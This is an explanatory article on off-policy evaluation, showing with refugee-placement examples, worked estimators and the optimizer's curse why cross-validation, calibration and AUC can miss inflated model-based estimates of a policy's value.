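# Why cross-validation, calibration and AUC can miss overoptimistic estimates of a policy's value

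## Estimating what a policy would achieve from past data

Hospitals choosing treatments, shops setting prices and agencies placing people in towns make the same kind of decision many times, and they record what they decided and what happened next. Analysts use these records to fit a model that predicts outcomes, then look for the decisions that score best under the model. They usually use the same model to estimate how much better these decisions would be than the old ones. This estimate is often too high, even when the model has passed the standard tests of predictive accuracy. Statisticians and computer scientists call the general problem off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one decision rule would do from data that a different rule produced.

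Refugee placement in the United States is a useful example. Each week the government assigns a batch of refugees to a resettlement agency, which must place them with its local affiliates without exceeding each affiliate's yearly capacity (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*). Many agencies record whether a person has a job 90 days after arrival (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*). For each past arrival, such an agency knows facts such as age, nationality and education, the town, and whether the person found work there, but not whether the person would have found work in another town.

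A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, here a town, to each case using the known facts about it. The *policy value* is the average outcome, here an employment rate, if the policy were applied to the whole population. *Logged data* are records of past cases, the action each received and the outcome that followed. The *logging policy* is the rule, often partly random, that chose those actions. A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened to a case under an action it did not receive. An *outcome model* is a fitted model that predicts the outcome of any case under any action, including actions that no similar case received.

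In the notation of Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, person $i$ went to town $A_i$, and $Y_i(a)$ is 1 if that person would have found work in town $a$ and 0 if not. A new policy $g$ would send the person to town $g_i$. Its value for $N$ people is

$$V(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(g_i).$$

The logged data contain only $Y_i(A_i)$, so we know a term of the sum only for people whom the new policy would send to the same place they went.

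### Why a test set can score a prediction but not a policy

To test a prediction model, an analyst sets aside part of the logged data, fits the model on the rest and compares its predictions with the outcomes of the people set aside. Every one of these people can be used in the comparison, because the model predicts whether they would find work in the town where the agency sent them, and the logged data include whether they did.

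A policy proposes new placements rather than predicting the results of old ones, and for most people in the test set it will propose a town where they never lived. Suppose the agency had placed people by an even lottery over 43 towns, the number in a simulation by Bastani and colleagues. About 23 of every 1,000 people would then have landed by chance in the town the new policy picks for them, and the data would contain no outcomes for the other 977 in the towns it picks for them.

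The most direct way to learn what a policy would achieve is to try it in a randomised trial. The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration did so between January 2020 and June 2023. For about 2,000 refugee cases, it randomised whether the recommended canton was optimised for employment or drawn to resemble existing practice, and neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that the optimised recommendations increased employment. But such a trial takes years, and in other settings cost, risk, ethics or law may prevent one, so most analysts have to estimate a policy's value from logged data.

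### Three ways to estimate policy value

The invented example below has three people and two towns, North and South. The agency tossed a fair coin to decide where each person went, so the probability of going to each town was 0.5. An outcome model, fitted earlier on other people, predicts each person's chance of work in each town. The new policy sends everyone to the town with the higher prediction for them.

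| Person | Town in the log | Found work? | Predicted chance, North | Predicted chance, South | New policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | yes | 0.7 | 0.4 | North |
| 2 | South | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | South |
| 3 | North | yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | South |

**Model-based evaluation** averages the outcome model's predictions for the actions that the policy chooses. With $\hat\mu_i(a)$ for the predicted outcome of person $i$ in town $a$,

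$$\hat V_{\text{MB}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat\mu_i(g_i).$$

In the example this gives (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.73. The calculation doesn't use the column that records who found work. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls this approach the direct method, as does much of the computer science literature.

**Inverse probability weighting (IPW)** ignores the model. It keeps only the people whose logged town matches the policy's choice, and divides each outcome by the probability $p_i$ with which the logging policy assigned that town:

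$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(A_i = g_i)\,\frac{Y_i}{p_i}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(A_i = g_i)$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Persons 1 and 2 match, so the estimate is (1/0.5 + 0/0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Dividing by 0.5 makes up for leaving out the people who don't match. Each person had a one-in-two chance of being assigned to the policy's town and counts double if assigned there, so each person counts once on average over many repetitions of the coin tosses. A common variant, which Bansak and colleagues use, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. The weights here sum to 4, so the variant gives 2/4, or 0.50.

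**Augmented IPW (AIPW)**, or doubly robust estimation, starts from the model's prediction and corrects it wherever the log allows:

$$\hat V_{\text{AIPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\hat\mu_i(g_i) + \mathbf{1}(A_i = g_i)\,\frac{Y_i - \hat\mu_i(A_i)}{p_i}\right].$$

Person 1 had a prediction of 0.7 and found work, so their term is 0.7 + (1 − 0.7)/0.5 = 1.3. Person 2 had the same prediction but did not find work, so their term is 0.7 + (0 − 0.7)/0.5 = −0.7. Person 3 does not match, so their term is the prediction, 0.8. The average of the three terms is 0.47.

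Three people are too few to support any conclusion about the towns, but the example shows how the methods behave. If person 2 had found a job, the IPW estimate would have been 1.33, an employment rate of 133%, and the AIPW estimate would have been 1.13. The model-based estimate would have stayed at 0.73, because further outcomes don't affect it once the model is fitted.

### What each estimator has to assume

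IPW needs assignment probabilities that are known or can be estimated well. It also needs *overlap*, which means that the logging policy must sometimes have taken the actions that the new policy would take. (Overlap is also called positivity or, in *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025), common support.) If the agency never sent anyone with a given set of needs to South, weighting cannot recover how such people would do there.

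There must also be no hidden confounding, which means that, given the recorded facts, the choice of town was unrelated to how well the person would do there. If officers had sent the most determined people to North after unrecorded interviews, North would look better than it is. For the American data, Bansak and colleagues use empirical checks and conversations with the agency to argue that officers placed people without family ties in a way unrelated to their expected outcomes. They also assume that one person's result does not depend on where the others go. That assumption matters for all three methods, and it could fail if a policy sent many people with the same trade to one small town.

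When these conditions hold, IPW is right on average, but its estimates can have high variance. If South were a small town that took one arrival in ten, each matching person there would count ten times, and the estimate would depend heavily on a few people's outcomes. The variance grows as the new policy departs further from the old one, as Zhu (2026) notes in *From Weighting to Modeling*.

AIPW is consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, if either the probabilities or the outcome model is correct. Its other requirements are the same as IPW's. When the probabilities are known, the correction for person $i$, averaged over the coin tosses, equals the prediction's error, $Y_i(g_i) - \hat\mu_i(g_i)$. Adding it to the prediction gives $Y_i(g_i)$, so the estimate is unbiased even with a poor model, although a poor model makes it noisier. This argument requires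 the analyst to fit the model and choose the policy on data other than those used for the evaluation.

Model-based evaluation does not need the assignment probabilities, and it returns an estimate even where there is no overlap. But the model must be unbiased over the pairs of person and town that the policy selects, because the error of the estimate is the model's average error over those pairs, and no term in the formula corrects it. Hidden confounding is a problem here too, because it distorts the data used to fit the model. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts typically fit the model without reference to the policy under evaluation, so it may be accurate for pairs that the policy never selects and inaccurate for those it does.

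*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) compares estimators on a synthetic data set with five actions and a known true value. The direct method had the narrowest confidence interval, about 0.017 wide, but the largest error, about 0.10. Its error did not shrink as the sample grew from 500 cases to 50,000, whereas the errors of the IPW family did. The error came from an outcome model of the wrong form combined with limited overlap. A richer model could have reduced it, but an analyst who saw only the interval would have had no reason to try one.

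The error need not be upward, but it tends to be when the same predictions were also used to choose the policy. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse.

### From a good model to a trusted estimate

The model-based estimate depends on the quality of the model, so its users offer evidence that the model is good, mostly using three measures. *Held-out error* is the average prediction error on logged cases that the analyst did not use to fit the model, and cross-validation estimates it by holding out each part of the data in turn. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies within a stated group of cases. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random case with a good outcome received a higher prediction than a random case with a bad one.

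Cross-validation, calibration and AUC are respectable tools, but all of them compare predictions with observed outcomes. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, covers calibration and AUC in its account of model evaluation and includes cross-validation in internal validation.

The step from there to a policy's value usually goes unstated, but Bastani and colleagues spell out an argument that would make it plausible. If the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, and either past assignment was random or the model family is rich enough to contain the truth, the predicted counterfactual outcomes should have little bias. If the analyst also evaluates the policy with a second model fitted on separate data, that model's errors should be independent of the policy, and the estimated gain should be about right.

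Random assignment does remove confounding, and using separate data does stop a policy from benefiting twice from the same noise. But the analyst measured accuracy on the pairs of person and town that the logging policy produced, and the argument requires accuracy on the pairs that the new policy would produce.

Medical statisticians have objected to a similar inference for a different reason. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues argue that good discrimination (which AUC measures) and good calibration are not enough to conclude that a model can aid decisions, because neither accounts for how much different mistakes harm the patient.

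### How common the practice is: a survey of one journal

Bastani and colleagues looked for the practice in *Management Science*, a leading journal for work that combines data analysis with decision-making. They searched a business database for peer-reviewed articles from 2015 to 2024 that contained words for data or estimation along with words for optimisation or policy, and found 875. They then used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, with 39 hand-labelled examples to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and stated an estimated improvement in the abstract. GPT-5.2 marked 111 papers as "yes" or "unclear". The researchers read these in full and kept 55.

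Of the 55 papers, 53 used model-based evaluation. In 35 of the 53, the same model produced and evaluated the policy, and the other 18 re-estimated a model of the same family. Most of the papers offered no justification. Those that did most often cited predictive accuracy (25 papers), though not always accuracy on held-out data. Nineteen cited stability, such as gains that changed little when the researchers resampled the data, and 7 cited calibration. (A paper could cite more than one.) Another 11 had held out a test set for the prediction model but did not use it to evaluate the policy, and only 4 fitted a separate evaluation model on separate data. Nine reported a confidence interval for the gain, but none of those intervals accounted for the search that produced the policy.

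There are reasons for this besides carelessness. Almost all the papers used observational data and none used data from a randomised trial, so they lacked the known assignment probabilities that make IPW safe. Of the 53 papers, 24 were on revenue management, where decisions are often prices. With many possible prices, few logged cases will match any new policy exactly. The habit also extends beyond opaque machine learning, since 35 papers used simple parametric models such as linear or logistic regression and only 5 used machine learning models.

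The figure of 53 out of 55 covers only papers that advertised a gain in the abstract and evaluated it on historical data. The survey would have excluded a paper that tested its policy in a field experiment, so it does not show that 96% of research on data-driven decisions skips real-world tests. Nobody read the full text of the 764 papers that the language model rejected, some of which may have qualified. Other fields may well have other habits; doubly robust methods, for example, have a long history in biostatistics. The survey also comes from researchers who argue against the practice, and sorting papers by the justification they give takes some judgement. Within those limits, it is good evidence that model-based evaluation was the normal way to support a headline gain in a leading journal, and that reviewers accepted it. The survey did not measure how far any of the 53 reported gains exceeds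 the truth, which depends on the errors of that paper's model at the decisions its policy chose.

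## How optimisation turns small prediction errors into a large overestimate

A model's errors can be much larger on average for the decisions a new policy makes than for past decisions. To see how much larger, let $\mu_i(a)$ be person $i$'s true chance of finding work in town $a$, and let $\hat\mu_i(a)$ be the model's prediction, as before. The error $r_i(a) = \hat\mu_i(a) - \mu_i(a)$ is positive where the model is too optimistic.

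### One set of errors, two averages

Leaving aside luck in individual outcomes, the policy's true value is the average of $\mu_i(g_i)$, so the bias of the model-based estimate is the model's average error over the towns $g_i$ that the new policy picks:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(g_i).$$

Bastani and colleagues base their critique on this identity. A held-out test also averages the model's errors (usually squared, so that positive and negative errors don't cancel), but over the towns $A_i$ to which the logging policy sent people. With 43 towns, few pairs of person and town appear in both averages.

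Weights connect the two averages. Let $p_i(a)$ be the probability that the logging policy sent person $i$ to town $a$, and $\pi_i(a)$ the probability that the new policy would, which is 1 for the town it picks and 0 for the rest. Their ratio is $w_i(a) = \pi_i(a)/p_i(a)$. If $\mathbb{E}_p$ stands for an average over people and over the towns the logging policy might have given them, then

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_p[\,w\,r\,],$$

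because multiplying by $w$ cancels the old probability and puts the new one in its place. IPW does the same thing with outcomes instead of errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root mean squares of its two factors, then gives

$$|\text{bias}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}\;\times\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[r^2]}.$$

The term in $r$ is the model's root mean squared error on logged pairs, measured against people's true chances of finding work rather than whether they found it. The term in $w$ measures how far the new policy departs from the old one.

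If the logging policy assigned people to 43 towns uniformly at random, $w$ is 43 for the town that the new policy picks and 0 for the other 42. The average of $w^2$ is then $43^2/43 = 43$, and its square root is about 6.6. A model with a root mean squared error of 0.05 could therefore misstate the policy's value by up to 6.6 × 0.05 ≈ 0.33. If the true employment rate under the policy were 0.34, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.67. It would be 0.67 if the model were 33 percentage points too high for the town picked for each person and exactly right for every other town.

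The limit on the error depends heavily on the logging policy. If the logging policy chose between two towns with a fair coin, the same model could be wrong by at most 0.07. If the new policy sent each person to a town that the logging policy had a one-in-a-hundred chance of choosing for them, the limit would be 0.50. If the logging policy never used those towns, there would be no limit.

Other work on off-policy evaluation contains bounds of the same form. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) bounds a bias by the square root of a product of two terms, one for the outcome model's error and one for the weights. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proves a version for sequences of decisions, in which each weight applies to a whole sequence and can become very large if the two policies differ at many steps.

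### The optimizer's curse

The bound is a worst case and does not account for how the analyst chose the policy. *CANDOR* (2024) shows that the model-based estimate is unbiased when the analyst fixes the policy in advance, without looking at any predictions. This result requires that the model family can represent the truth and that the training data include every action the policy might take in every situation. The model still makes errors, but the policy is as likely to choose actions the model undervalues as actions it overvalues.

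That changes when the analyst picks the policy because it scores well under the model. The simplest case has several options with unknown true values $v_i$ and an unbiased estimate $\hat v_i$ of each. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof that the winning estimate is too high on average:

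$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. Since $i'$ does not depend on the estimates, its estimate is right on average, so the last expression averages zero. The first expression, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise can change the choice.

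People in several fields described this effect separately. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trace it to work by Capen and colleagues in 1971 on auctions of things worth about the same to every bidder. The winner of such an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value, hence the name "winner's curse". Rasmusen (1992) cites 1970s papers on corporate finance by Brown and by Smidt, and relates the effect to regression to the mean. A project that looks unusually profitable is probably less profitable than it looks, and one that looks unusually bad is probably better than it looks. Firms reject the projects that look bad, so they see only the disappointing results. Harrison and March, writing about managers' decisions in 1984, called the gap between the result and the forecast "postdecision surprise".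 The term "optimizer's curse" comes from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts Smith and Winkler.

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are all truly worth zero. The estimates of their value are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. The table below gives Smith and Winkler's results for other numbers of equal options, and figures for 43 and 100 options from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page. The last two columns show the resulting overestimate for two sizes of prediction error.

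| Equal options | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Inflation if the standard deviation is 0.05 | Inflation if it is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 43 | 2.19 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Inflation is proportional to the size of the errors but grows much more slowly with the number of options. For $n$ options and errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, it cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and going from 10 options to 100 adds slightly less than $\sigma$. Most of the inflation comes from the first ten or so options, so an agency with a dozen towns has little reason to feel safer than one with 43.

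True differences between the options weaken the curse, because noise then changes the choice less often. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with estimates of standard deviation 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) explains that the figures first published for this case came from a faulty simulation and were much too low. With Δ = 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first published. With Δ = 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21.

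The size of the overestimate also depends on how the errors are correlated across options. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the analyst will pick that one. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's estimate is right on average. In refugee placement, an error that raises a person's predictions equally in every town doesn't change where the policy sends them, so the winner's curse comes from errors in the predicted differences between towns.

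An option can be a good choice even when its value is overestimated. For experiments that compare several treatments, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) splits the winner's inflation, its estimate minus its true value, into two parts. Suppose the winner's estimate is 0.45, its true value is 0.34, and the best treatment's true value is 0.38. The inflation of 0.11 consists of 0.07 by which the estimate exceeds the best treatment's true value, plus 0.04 of *regret*, the loss from picking the wrong treatment. In the paper's simulations, picking the treatment with the highest estimate kept regret low whenever the treatments really differed, so the inflation is a reason to distrust the winner's estimate but not to pick a different treatment.

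*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) relates the optimiser's curse to overfitting in machine learning. A decision chosen to have the lowest average cost on a sample tends to have a higher average cost on new cases, much as a model fitted closely to its training data tends to do worse on other data.

### An example with 43 identical towns

The following example shows the size of the overestimate when no assignment of people to towns can raise employment. Each person has the same true chance of finding work in all 43 towns, and these chances vary between people with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.15. For each person and town, the model predicts the person's true chance plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The 43 towns and the 34% employment rate match the refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues,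 and the two standard deviations are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

For a person whose true chance of finding work is 0.34, most of the model's 43 predictions lie between 0.24 and 0.44, but the highest is on average 0.34 + 2.19 × 0.05, or about 0.45. A policy that sends each person to the town with their highest prediction therefore has an estimated value of about 0.45. That is a predicted gain of 0.11, or roughly a third, over the 34% of people who would find work under any placement. The true gain is zero because each person has the same chance of finding work in every town.

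A model with errors this small would also do well on held-out error, calibration and AUC. If the logging policy chose uniformly at random, the model's errors on the logged pairs average zero, with a root mean square of 0.05. Its errors average 0.11 on the pairs that the new policy picks, which is a third of the Cauchy–Schwarz bound of 0.33. They would reach that bound only if all of the model's error fell on the chosen pairs. Here the errors are spread evenly, and the policy just picks the pairs with the highest errors.

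Placing more people would not lower the estimate. With 1,000 people, its standard error would be about 0.005. A conventional 95% confidence interval reflects only the variation between people, so it would run from about 0.44 to 0.46, well above the true value of 0.34.

The inflation is this large because the policy chooses separately for each person. Suppose the agency had to send all 1,000 people to the one town with the highest average prediction. The independent errors would mostly cancel within each town's average, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.0016, and the best of the 43 averages would be too high by only 0.0035. When the policy chooses person by person, it selects a high error for each person, so averaging the selected predictions doesn't cancel the errors. Bastani and colleagues (2025) write that complex policies based on detailed personal data greatly worsen the curse.

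In the example, a normal distribution with this mean and spread would put about 1% of people's chances below zero, which is impossible. This hardly affects the inflation, because each person's chance is the same in all 43 towns and does not affect which town looks best. Real errors need not be normal or independent, and errors shared between towns would reduce the inflation, as in the two-option case above.

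The towns also have no capacity limits. Each town would have the best predicted outcome for about 23 of every 1,000 people, so equal limits slightly above 23 would change little. Unequal limits would push more people into towns with their second- or third-best predicted outcome, making the overestimate somewhat smaller.

### Where the errors come from

The example assumes errors of 0.05. In a fitted model, such errors can come from sampling noise, a model family that is too simple, or regularisation, and the source determines whether more data would help.

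Smith and Winkler's numbers come from sampling noise. An employment rate of 0.34 estimated from 90 people has a standard error of 0.05, and halving that error takes 360 people. An agency with 33,000 past cases, the size of the training set in the refugee simulation, has about 770 per town on average. If it divides each town's arrivals into eight groups by age and schooling, each group has fewer than 100 people on average.

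Some predictions are also noisier than others. The variance formula in *CANDOR* includes one over the number of training cases that received a given action in a given situation, so predictions are noisiest for actions that the logging policy rarely took in that situation. Because noisy predictions produce most of the extreme values, a policy that picks the highest prediction will tend to pick towns with little data. Sampling noise shrinks as data accumulate.

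A model family that is too simple leaves errors that no amount of data can remove. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case with a single treatment, such as a dose, that can take any level from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 to its maximum at a treatment level $t_0$ close to 1, then falls steeply back to 0. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data from random assignment and fits a straight line through the origin.

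With $t_0 = 0.99$ and a maximum outcome of 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and a root mean squared error of just under 0.06. The line is highest at a level of 1, so the policy chooses that level, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 but the true outcome is 0. Refitting the line on fresh data would give the same line and the same wrong prediction.

The researchers acknowledge that few real outcomes collapse so abruptly, but they argue that models with many inputs leave far more room for errors of this kind. For example, a linear model might assume that each extra year of schooling improves a person's chances in a town by the same amount. If schooling stops helping there after twelve years, the model will overestimate the chances of the people with the most schooling, and the policy will tend to send them to that town.

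The overestimate comes from errors in the model's averages. Missing facts about people would not cause it on their own. Suppose that people were assigned to towns at random, and that the model uses only age but predicts the correct average for each age in each town. It will be wrong about most individuals, but those errors cancel among people of the same age whom the policy sends to the same town.

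An analyst can avoid an overly simple model by using a flexible one, but flexible models need *regularisation*, which pulls estimates towards simple values so that the model doesn't fit noise. Random forests do this by averaging many decision trees, and ridge regression does it by penalising large coefficients. Bastani and colleagues use ridge regression in an example with two locations, A and B, to show that regularisation can also inflate a policy's estimated value.

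Almost all past arrivals went to location B rather than A. A person's outcome is $bx$ in either location, where $b$ is positive and $x$ is a personal characteristic that averages zero, so the choice of location makes no difference. The model has one coefficient for the effect of $x$ everywhere and another for its extra effect in B. With so few people in A, the data are enough to estimate the sum of the two coefficients, $b$, but not how it divides between them. The ridge penalty favours an even split of $b/2$ each.

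Predictions for B are then correct, but the model predicts only $bx/2$ for A. Take $b = 1$ and a person with $x = -1$, whose true outcome is −1 in both places. The model predicts −1 in B and −0.5 in A, so the policy sends this person, and everyone else with negative $x$, to A. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, the policy's estimated value is too high by about $0.2b$. Held-out error remains low because few logged cases are in A. A second model fitted to separate data would split $b$ in nearly the same way, so evaluating the policy with that model would show nearly the same false gain.

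Regularisation can also reduce the overestimate, since shrinking noisy estimates towards a well-chosen prior is a standard correction for the optimizer's curse. But the ridge penalty here shrinks coefficients towards zero, whether or not zero is a sensible guess.

Bastani and colleagues prove that this inflation can persist while the model's error goes to zero, but in their proof A becomes rarer as the data set grows. If a fixed share of arrivals went to A and the analyst relaxed the penalty as data accumulated, the inflation would eventually disappear, as they point out for correctly specified models. This would take a long time for towns that receive few people and for people from countries with few arrivals.

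More data would therefore solve much of the problem for a sufficiently flexible model, but it would also make IPW precise enough to evaluate the policy without the model. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with "medium data", where there are enough cases to fit a model that looks accurate and stable but too few for a precise estimate without one. They put refugee placement, with about 30,000 cases, in this range. With 1,000 test cases in the 43-town example, the IPW estimate would have a standard error of about 0.12, so it could not reliably distinguish the predicted gain of 0.11 from no gain.

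## Cross-validation and held-out error

Analysts who defend a model-based estimate most often point to the model's accuracy, and cross-validation is a standard way to measure it. With 33,000 past refugee cases and ten groups, or "folds", it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into ten folds of 3,300.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model to the other 29,700 cases.
3. For each person in the fold set aside, use the model to predict the chance of finding work in the town where the agency sent them.
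4. Square the difference between this prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the person found work and 0 if not.
5. Do the same for each of the other nine folds, then average all 33,000 squared differences.

For yes-or-no outcomes, this average is the *Brier score*, and lower is better.

Cross-validation protects against a model that has memorised its training cases. Suppose a model copies the outcome of the most similar past arrival in the same town. On its training data, each person's closest match is themselves, so the model's error is zero. In cross-validation it has to copy someone else. In the 43-town example, its Brier score would be about 0.40 even if it always found someone with the same chance of work, which is worse than the 0.22 from predicting 0.34 for everyone. Analysts also use cross-validation to decide how complex a model should be and how strongly to regularise it.

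### What the average leaves out

Cross-validation scores a model's predictions only for the town where the agency sent each person. With 33,000 people and 43 towns, the model makes about 1.4 million predictions. The policy chooses among all of them, but cross-validation scores only 33,000, or 2.3%.

The score also weights errors by how often each assignment appears in the logged data. Suppose the model's predictions are 0.20 too high for everyone in a town that received 1% of past arrivals, and correct everywhere else. The error adds 0.01 × 0.20² = 0.0004 to the Brier score. If the towns are equally good and have no capacity limits, the policy will send everyone to that town, and its estimated value will be 0.20 too high.

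Finally, the score mixes the model's errors with luck. Even a model that predicts every person's true chance of finding work does not score zero, because the outcomes still vary by chance. If everyone in a population has a chance of 0.50, this perfect model scores 0.25. If everyone in another population has a chance of 0.05, a model that predicts 0.15 scores about 0.06. The second model gets a much lower, and therefore better, score even though its prediction is three times the true chance.

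For the 43-town example we can separate the two parts. With $\mu$ for the true chance, $\hat\mu$ for the prediction and $r$ for the model's error,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\hat\mu)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\mu(1-\mu)] + \mathbb{E}[r^2].$$

The true probabilities have a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so the first term, which is their own score, is 0.34 − 0.34² − 0.15², or about 0.202. The model's errors add 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of about 0.204.

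Few analysts would act on a Brier score difference of 0.0025, and most could not detect it, because with 1,000 test cases the score has a standard error of about 0.005. They also would not know that a perfect model would score 0.202, which is known here only because the example is invented. They would see only that the model scores 0.204 and a constant guess scores 0.224. The model achieves about 89% of the improvement over a constant guess that a perfect model would, yet it overestimates the policy's value by 0.11.

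A different model could have the same Brier score and no inflation if its error for each person were the same in all 43 towns. If the standard deviation of this shared error were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the score would be 0.212, and cross-validation would favour the original model even though its estimate is inflated.

Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, make the same point with two treatments. One model's predictions are slightly too high for the first treatment and too low by the same amount for the second. Another model's predictions are too high for both treatments by the same, larger amount. The first model predicts outcomes more accurately, but its estimate of the difference between the treatments is off by twice its error on each outcome, while the second model's estimate of the difference is exactly right.

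### A straight line fitted to unlimited data

The straight-line example of Bastani and colleagues does not depend on luck or small samples. Let $f(t)$ be the true outcome at treatment level $t$, which peaks at 1 when $t = 1-\varepsilon$ and drops to 0 at $t = 1$. Past treatments were spread evenly over all levels, and the fitted line is $\hat f(t) = \beta t$.

The least-squares slope is the average of $t f(t)$ divided by the average of $t^2$. These averages are $(2-\varepsilon)/6$ and $1/3$, so

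$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The average of $f(t)^2$ is also $1/3$, and the line accounts for $\beta^2/3$ of it, which leaves a mean squared error of

$$\frac{1-\beta^2}{3} = \frac{\varepsilon(4-\varepsilon)}{12}.$$

The policy chooses $t = 1$, where the line predicts $\beta$ and the true outcome is 0, so the overestimate equals the slope.

| Width of the drop, ε | Mean squared error | Share of variance explained | Overestimate of the policy's value |
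|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0325 | 61% | 0.950 |
| 0.03 | 0.0099 | 88% | 0.985 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 96% | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 99.6% | 0.9995 |

As the drop narrows, the model becomes more accurate and the overestimate grows. With ε = 0.03, the mean squared error is about 1% of the squared maximum outcome. Past treatments were spread evenly and produced an average outcome of 0.5, so the model predicts that the new policy would nearly double the average, when it would actually reduce it to zero.

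There is no overfitting here for cross-validation to expose, since the error on held-out cases equals the error on training cases.

The held-out cases contain evidence of the problem, but it is hard to see in their average error. With ε = 0.03, the line is within 0.045 of the truth at every level up to 0.97. About 94% of the squared error comes from the top 3% of levels, where the root mean squared error is 0.56. An analyst would notice this immediately in a plot of the errors against the treatment level, which is easy to make for one treatment and no personal data. With age, education, nationality and 43 towns, there are too many combinations to plot, and most contain few cases.

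### Held-out error as a warning sign

Held-out error might still serve as a rough warning if estimates based on less accurate models tended to be less reliable. Li (2026) tested this in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, using policies that treat a fixed share of people, those with the highest predicted benefit.

Li used three simulated outcome processes with known true values. One was entirely synthetic, and the other two added simulated outcomes to real personal records. For each process, Li fitted three outcome models: gradient-boosted trees (a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees), a version limited to very shallow trees, and a linear ridge regression. Li compared each model's held-out error, divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes, with the actual error of the model-based estimate.

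Across the three processes, the rank correlation between the two was about −0.10. Held-out error had an AUC of 0.48 for flagging unreliable estimates, where chance is 0.50.

Li attributes the failure to noise. When a process has very noisy outcomes, every model has a high held-out error, even one that estimates the averages well. Within a single process, where the noise stays the same, the correlation was as high as +0.42. Held-out error may therefore help an analyst compare models on one data set, but the result does not support a general rule that an error below some threshold makes an estimate safe.

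The effect of a worse model also varied between processes. On the synthetic process, switching from the flexible trees to the shallow ones raised the typical error of the model-based estimate from 3.6% of the policy's value to 9.9%. On another, switching from the flexible trees to the linear model lowered it from 1.4% to 0.6%.

The test was small, with only three processes and two actions, and Li simulated the logging policy, giving every action at least a 2% chance of being chosen. Li also counted both overestimates and underestimates as errors, and chose the policies on separate data, which removes part of the winner's curse. The test is evidence against using held-out error as a general screen for unreliable estimates, but it does not show how well held-out error detects overestimates.

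### Choosing between models by prediction error

Analysts also use cross-validation to choose between models fitted to the same data. Noise matters less here because it raises every model's error by the same amount on average. But the model that best predicts outcomes may not best predict the differences in outcome between actions, which the policy relies on.

*How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated treatment that prevents deaths among very sick patients and does little for the rest. A random forest predicts deaths better overall than a linear model, but few very sick patients went untreated, so the forest's estimates for those patients are skewed towards the outcomes of treated ones. The true relationship isn't linear, but the linear model extrapolates better to untreated, very sick patients,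 so it estimates the treatment's effect better.

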